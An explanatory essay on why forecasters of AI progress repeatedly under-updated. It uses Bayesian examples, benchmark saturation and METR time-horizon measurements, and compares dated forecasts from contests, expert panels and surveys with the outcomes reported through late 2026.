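# Why observers under-update on AI progress even when they know they do

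## What is under-updating, and how does it differ from a wrong forecast?

In March 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra revisited seven-week-old forecasts of AI's software skills and judged them already much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Other forecasters, AI researchers and commentators have also repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and some have admitted this in public and then done it again. One possible explanation is that they under-update, meaning that they change their beliefs by less than the evidence warrants. The question is whether they do, and if so, why knowing about the habit doesn't seem to cure it.

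A forecast can turn out too low for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistake about evidence, so the error alone does not show that the forecaster under-updated.

### How far a belief should move

Probability theory gives an exact answer to how far a belief should move, provided one can say how probable the evidence was under each of the rival views. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, is:

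posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives one hypothesis over its rival before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose a forecaster is using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, to judge whether AI progress is fast or slow. The forecaster expects this year's best score to be about 60% if progress is fast and about 45% if it is slow. They think slow progress is three times as likely, so the prior odds on "fast" are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Then a new system scores 60%. The forecaster estimates that the chance of a score of 60% or more was 1 in 2 if progress is fast and 1 in 12 if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, the posterior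 odds are 6 to 3, and the probability of "fast" should rise from 25% to 67%.

Now suppose the forecaster moves only to 40%. Those are odds of 2 to 3, which would be right if the likelihood ratio were 2. The forecaster has updated in the right direction, but too little. Psychologists who find this pattern in the laboratory call it conservatism.

Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the likelihood ratio themselves. Someone who suspects that developers train their systems on problems much like the benchmark's might put the chance of a high score at one half if progress is fast and one third if it is slow. That gives a ratio of 1.5, which raises a 25% prior that progress is fast to only 33%. This small update is correct given those estimates. The estimates may be wrong, but that is a different error from under-updating, and more evidence about benchmarks would be the way to correct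 it. A charge of under-updating therefore always depends on a claim about how strong the evidence was, and much of the disagreement about AI forecasts is probably disagreement about that.

### Four things that look alike from outside

A headline about experts surprised by AI could have any of these behind it:

- An underestimate is a forecast below the outcome, whatever the reason. One forecast and one outcome are enough to establish it.
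- A bias in level is a tendency for forecasts to fall on the same side of the outcome, on average, over many questions.
- Under-updating is too small a revision after evidence. To see it one needs the forecast before, the forecast after, and some idea of what the evidence in between was worth.
- Ranges that are too narrow are a failure of stated confidence. If outcomes land inside a forecaster's 80% ranges only half the time, the ranges are too narrow, even if the misses fall equally above and below.

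The forecaster in the example underestimated the score without doing anything wrong. Weighting the two hypotheses by their probabilities gives an expected score of about 49%, and the result was 60%. That was surprising, but under the same beliefs a score that high should occur about 19% of the time. Moving to 67% was then the correct response.

Someone who under-updates can also make an accurate forecast. Suppose that next year's score should be about 85% if progress is fast and about 70% if it is slow. The forecaster who moved to a 67% probability of fast progress expects a score of 80%. A colleague who started from the same place, saw the same evidence and stopped at 40% expects 76%. If a developer then delays a strong model by a month and the year closes at 76%, the colleague's forecast is exactly right even though the colleague updated too little. One outcome isn't enough to reveal the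 faulty update. A long record can reveal it, and so can the pattern of revisions, since someone who takes in the evidence fully each time should not keep revising in a predictable direction.

A bias in level can sit alongside revisions of exactly the right size. A forecaster who is ten points low every year, but whose forecasts rise as fast as the scores do, is responding properly to each year's news and starting from the wrong place. Adding ten points would repair it. (There is a complication, which is that a string of misses on the same side is evidence too, and a forecaster who never adds the ten points is failing to update on that.)

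Narrow ranges are the easiest to mistake for under-updating, because they cause small revisions. Take a forecaster who believes that a score rises by 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of *s* around that belief, and who then sees a measurement of 20 points with a measurement error of standard deviation *e*. If both follow the bell curve, Bayes' theorem gives:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (measurement − old estimate), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

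Let *e* be 4 points. A forecaster with *s* = 8 should move to 18 points a year, while one with *s* = 2, who was very sure of the old figure, should move only to 12. The second forecaster's revision follows exactly from the prior, though an onlooker would say that this forecaster had ignored the news. The mistake was claiming to know the rate that precisely before the news arrived.

### What a benchmark score measures

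Most of the evidence is benchmark scores, which follow an S-curve over time, and this makes both forecasting and updating harder. The tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A weak system fails nearly all of them, and its successors can improve a good deal before the score rises much. The score climbs quickly once systems reach the difficulty of most of the tasks. It flattens near the top when only the hardest tasks remain, along with any that have faulty answer keys.

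Suppose that ability grows by one equal step a year and that a benchmark score is a logistic function of ability, the standard S-shaped formula. A score that starts at 2% then rises to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53% and 75%. Anyone who draws a straight line through the first two scores expects 8% in the third year and 17% in the sixth, instead of 13% and 75%. Near the top of the curve, a straight line overshoots, because a full year's step takes a score only from 95% to 98%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature.

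Benchmarks now routinely reach saturation, the point where scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 model, OpenAI reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Nobody can tell from such scores how much better the next model is. Benchmark builders also tend to pick tasks that current systems fail, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, so scores on each replacement start low and can't be read as a continuation of the old ones.

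### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a way round this. They use an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where they had no usable human time they relied on an estimate. Then they ran each AI on each task about eight times, with a program marking every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

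probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the value to be estimated. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With *h* at two hours and β at 0.86, the AI has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found about the same spread, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They plotted the horizons against release dates and found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

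The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster. It also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

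METR's time-horizon measure puts GPT-2 and a 2026 model on one axis, which no ordinary benchmark could do, but the scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a curve that could bend and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

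### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by Cotra's count, still only 19 of its software tasks would take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Once an AI passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at or beyond the edge of the data, and a different result on a couple of tasks will move that crossing point a lot. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

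Other weaknesses also grow with task length. No human has been timed on most of the longer tasks, so their lengths are estimates, as one of the paper's main authors acknowledged in a note for METR. Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

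How far a forecaster should have moved depends on how precise the measurement was. A reading of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, barely distinguishes a true figure of 10 hours from one of 20. The likelihood ratio between those two is close to 1, so a small revision is right. The same reading is strong evidence against 2 hours. Evidence about the rate of growth is firmer than evidence about any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

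*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses why adding longer tasks is hard: most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained. METR extended the suite on 20 November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models did worse where the work called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

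Whether a forecast was wrong depends on which outcome it was about. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Someone who expected slow progress on messy real work may not have underestimated progress, even if others said the chart proved them wrong.

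### Who the forecasters are

Different groups of observers leave different kinds of record. The largest published forecasts by specialists come from surveys in which organisers ask thousands of researchers with papers at the main machine-learning conferences when AI will reach certain milestones. Most don't reply, and those who do are largely different people each time, so a shift in the median between two surveys doesn't show that any one person revised their forecast.

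Expert panels are smaller. An organiser recruits specialists, often pays them, and asks them all the same questions, sometimes after they have read one another's reasons. If the organiser asks them again after new results come in, the organiser can see how their answers changed.

Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers introduced the label for the top 2% of participants in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. The questions were mostly geopolitical, so superforecasters are selected for general forecasting skill, not knowledge of AI.

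Opinion polls and open forecasting websites record the public's views. On the websites, anyone can enter a probability and change it at any time. The sites keep every change with its date, which makes them the richest source on revisions, though a site's median also moves when new people join. A few individuals, such as Cotra, publish dated probability forecasts and later score them. They are the people most likely to know that their earlier forecasts were too low.

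## Which forecasts of AI progress turned out too low?

Since 2021, several organisers have collected dated numerical forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with the results. Most forecasts about benchmarks, mathematics and the revenue of AI companies were too low. The size of a miss is harder to establish because it can be measured in points, in years, or by the probability that forecasters had given to the actual outcome.

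### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prize money for accuracy. Entrants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of several benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level.

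The best score on MATH was about 7% when the Hypermind forecasters predicted about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Even this was faster progress than Steinhardt had expected. The best score in June 2022 was 50%, roughly the forecasters' figure for 2025. On MMLU, the best score at the start was 44%. The forecasters expected 57% a year later, but it reached 68%.

The forecasters missed by more than three times as many points on MATH as on MMLU. But a point represents different amounts of progress at different places on an S-curve, so a fairer comparison first converts each score *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which undoes the logistic formula. On that scale, they expected the MATH score to rise by 0.7, and it rose by 2.6, nearly four times as much. They expected the MMLU score to rise by 0.5, and it rose by 1.0, so even where the miss looks modest in points, they expected only about half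 the progress that occurred.

The MATH result also shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on its deadline. It came from Google's Minerva model, and the researchers posted their paper on 29 June 2022, one day before the cut-off. If they had posted it a week later, the forecast for June 2022 would have looked far better, although the forecasters would have been just as wrong about AI.

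When Steinhardt scored the first round, the results on MATH and MMLU both lay far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, so their central forecasts were too low and their ranges too narrow. Of the two other benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, one came in slightly above the forecast and one below it. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June, and a year later he compared them with other forecasters'. The best scores by then were about 70% on MATH and 86% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, mainly because their MMLU forecast was well below the result, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus came close.

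### The persuasion tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a much larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology for forecasts on 172 questions. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposed views could persuade one another, and whether skill at short-term forecasting went with particular views of long-term risks. In 2025 they scored the 38 questions whose answers were known.

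Four of those answers concerned AI performance. Three were scores, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had placed on the outcome that occurred:

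- MATH: superforecasters 9.3%, domain experts 21.4%
- MMLU: superforecasters 7.2%, domain experts 25%
- QuALITY: superforecasters 20.1%, domain experts 43.5%
- Olympiad gold: superforecasters 2.3%, domain experts 8.6%

On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. A low probability on one question proves little, since improbable things happen, and the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was not much of a miss. The stronger evidence against both groups is that the benchmark scores and the Olympiad result all showed faster progress than they had forecast.

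The figures are also evidence about which group understood AI better. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. Multiplied together, these would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but a stronger generation of language models improves all of them at once. If the results were completely dependent, they would amount to one piece of evidence with a ratio between 2 and 4. The right figure is somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer the low end, since the same few models produced most of the gains.

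The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness on AI did not extend to forecasting in general. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much progress in green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so neither group was simply sceptical of new technology.

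The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The comparison covers every topic at once, however, so it doesn't show how well a trend line would have done on the AI questions alone. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

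### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about AI every month. They include 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the share when they made the forecast.

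Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with what happened. For FrontierMath, Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In an early wave of the panel, 23% of the experts predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030.

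Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard competitive-programming problems, were also too low. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average among experts, superforecasters and the public. The best system had scored 53% a year before that deadline. AI systems passed Todd's relatively optimistic forecasts on both benchmarks within months.

The panel's forecast of how much people use AI was closer, though still a little low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025. That was about the level in November 2024, so in effect they forecast no growth over the year. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was only slightly higher in absolute terms and fell inside Todd's own interval.

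Forecasts of annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario whose pace of AI progress many readers thought extreme, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than a test score, since it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers sign up. But the low revenue forecasts show that the forecasters' error was not confined to tests that developers might train their systems to pass.

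Todd's informal forecasts fared much the same. In a March 2025 article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Todd described what AI would look like by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and critics accused the article of repeating company hype. Todd now judges that about three of its figures are on track and three or four underestimated progress. Todd is assessing their own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, but the benchmark results are public and the misses are too large to depend on how strictly they are judged.

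### Time horizons in 2026

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to compare with one another, because each one implies a rate of growth. If the horizon has to go from a starting value to a target, the number of doublings required is

n = log₂(target / start)

and dividing the months available by *n* gives the doubling time that the forecaster was, in effect, assuming. The long-run figure for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year. METR's original report also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, though on only six data points. Its January 2026 revision of the task suite supported the faster rate. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts it at tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

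Late in 2025, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR staff member polled colleagues on how long it would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median slightly above 20 hours, which would require the horizon to double about every four and a half months for 13 months. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about 10 hours.

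Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 with a median time horizon of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest published horizon by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would lead to a little under 20 hours, and raised the figure because growth might have sped up. The 24-hour median assumes that the horizon doubles about every five months.

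The LEAP panel answered a similar question about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The best published measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' median implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is almost exactly the old long-run rate. METR had published evidence for a faster rate three months earlier. At that rate the horizon would have reached about seven and a half hours by the end of the year, and Todd forecast 6 hours.

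On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median forecast and came within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

The panel also started from an old measurement, a horizon of 1.5 hours. This was the best published figure, but developers may already have had better systems. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every release. When it published the Mythos figure, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon. This delay explains part of the panel's error, and forecasters could have allowed for it.

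It is less clear whether the 24-hour and 20-hour forecasts were too low. By March, Cotra thought they were, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon appeared to have more than doubled in the two and a half months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and one more doubling in ten months would meet Cotra's year-end median. But the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, hardly more than its estimate for Opus 4.5.

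Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours also gives a rough estimate of its 50% horizon. In METR's first paper, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. METR's best readings in early 2026 were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. Multiplying 3.1 hours by four to eight gives a 50% horizon of 12 to 25 hours. So by May, AI may have reached the median forecast of METR's staff, or may have only just passed half of it.

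METR's task suite couldn't settle the matter. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to what the model could do, but found none. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, and thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Respondents to the staff poll had allowed for the difficulty of measurement, giving on average only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable figure for the end of 2026. By November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR judged that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

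Whether forecasts in hours were too low also depends on how METR calculates time horizons. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to account for people who tried a task and failed, which made them 28% to 47% longer. The Mythos reading would then be four hours or more, above all three of the panel's medians. But the starting figure of 1.5 hours would rise too, so the comparison of growth rates would barely change.

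### Mathematics

The forecasts that fell furthest short were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before AI entered the field.

In December 2024 the organisers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind. They had run similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. More than a thousand researchers with papers at leading conferences took part, and the results came out in September 2026. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054.

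LEAP's question was easier to satisfy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes it as the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2025, the median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The superforecaster interviewed did not find the question harder than others, though the only precedent was the one problem mathematicians had already solved. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

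On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until the model got ahead of Alpöge near the end. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

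A gap of 28 years between a median of 2054 and an event in 2026 sounds like a wild error. A median is only the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not, however, and it leaves some probability for every earlier year. Suppose that a researcher with a median of 2054 thought the yearly chance was constant. Half the probability would then run out over 29 and a half years, and the chance of a solution within the first 21 months would be:

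1 − 0.5^(1.75 / 29.5) ≈ 4%

On that assumption, the researchers had given the outcome a 1-in-25 chance. That was still a bad forecast, but about as bad as the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result, which nobody would have described as an error of decades.

How wrong a forecast was depends partly on how its question was worded. LEAP's question counts substantial help from AI, so both proofs satisfy it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Journals can take years over a long proof, so that question might stay open well after the mathematics is finished. The AI did not work fully independently on the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided it. Its independence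 on Navier–Stokes is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

That dispute has little bearing on whether AI researchers underestimated AI. By October, as Todd notes, OpenAI had announced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. The forecasts were therefore wrong about a whole class of work, which one lucky result can't explain.

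### The misses side by side

The table lists the forecasts that already have an outcome to compare with. If a forecast's deadline hasn't passed, the table uses the latest measurement as the outcome.

| Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind entrants, August 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points, about three years |
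| Hypermind entrants, August 2021 | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | A 1-in-43 event |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | A 1-in-12 event |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median about 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years |
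| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | 71% above forecast |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened, September 2026 | A 1-in-10 event |
| Todd, for LEAP | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | 62 points, with three months left |
| Todd, for LEAP | Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | 30 points, a year early |
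| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | 11% above, five months early |
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Just over 20 hours | Roughly 12 to 25 hours in May | Undecided |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Roughly 12 to 25 hours in May | Undecided |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May | 91% reached, seven months early |

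The list is tilted towards low forecasts because they can be proved wrong sooner. A forecast for the end of 2026 is proved too low on the day AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may well turn out too high, but a scorecard published in October could not count it as a miss. The bias is worse for questions that ask in what year AI will do something. If AI had made no progress in mathematics, a researcher's forecast of 2035 could not have been proved wrong until 2035.

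Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, since the date arrives whether progress was fast or slow. Steinhardt's contest used such questions, as did the persuasion tournament for its three benchmarks. The tournament's Olympiad question, however, could resolve this soon only because AI succeeded early. Without that question, the average probability that superforecasters in the tournament gave to the actual outcomes rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Forecasts on the fixed-date questions were still too low, but by less than a count of famous surprises would suggest.

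## Which forecasts were accurate or too high?

Some forecasts of AI progress have been almost exactly right, and a few have been too high. Some of the most accurate came from 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, around the beginning of 2025. They forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year, along with company revenue, risk ratings and public opinion. Every question had a fixed date, so a forecast could turn out too high as easily as too low.

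### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reviewed the answers a year later. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so most already believed in fast progress.

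The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
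| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Problems from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their overestimate on SWE-bench Verified looks much smaller in percentage points than their underestimate on Cybench, but on a log-odds scale both forecasts were off by about a factor of two. They expected SWE-bench Verified to rise by 1.1 and it rose by 0.5, while they expected Cybench to rise by 1.1 and it rose by 2.1. Across the four benchmarks with percentage scores, they expected about 80% of the total rise.

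The final RE-Bench score may also be a slight underestimate. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested.

Among the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, some had not extrapolated from earlier Cybench scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. Several argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench and that scores climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considered these SWE-bench arguments sound and could not explain why the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions don't seem to be the reason, since separate checks suggest that only 5% to 10% are flawed.

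Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate. Forecasting well once did not guarantee accuracy later either. Cotra came third out of the 421, but by March 2026 she judged a new set of her own forecasts much too low.

The respondents did worse on questions outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but the true figure was closer to five. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, which explains part of the miss. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

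AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training create CBRN threats.

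### How fast was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the best-known forecasts of very fast progress. In its scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people over the course of 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so progress slower than the scenario may still match what they expected overall.

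In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. It put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

The overall percentage depends a good deal on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was growing mostly as predicted. Averaging over all 15 gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%, because they regard computing power as a less direct sign of progress than what the models can do.

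The individual results differ widely. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so it rose about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. AI sped up software research less than the scenario had assumed, and the authors now think this is mainly because they overestimated the speedup at the starting point.

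The published forecast for METR's time horizons was too high, but the model behind it was about right. The graph contained an error, so it didn't plot the model correctly. The 80% horizon was moving at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model.

By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought that one important quantity, how much AI was speeding up AI development, was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this puts the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario.

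Outsiders can't check that estimate well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the lower end of METR's range, the five-month lead would probably disappear. The scenario was too fast for 2025 on most of what its authors measured, and it is still unclear whether it will be too fast for 2027.

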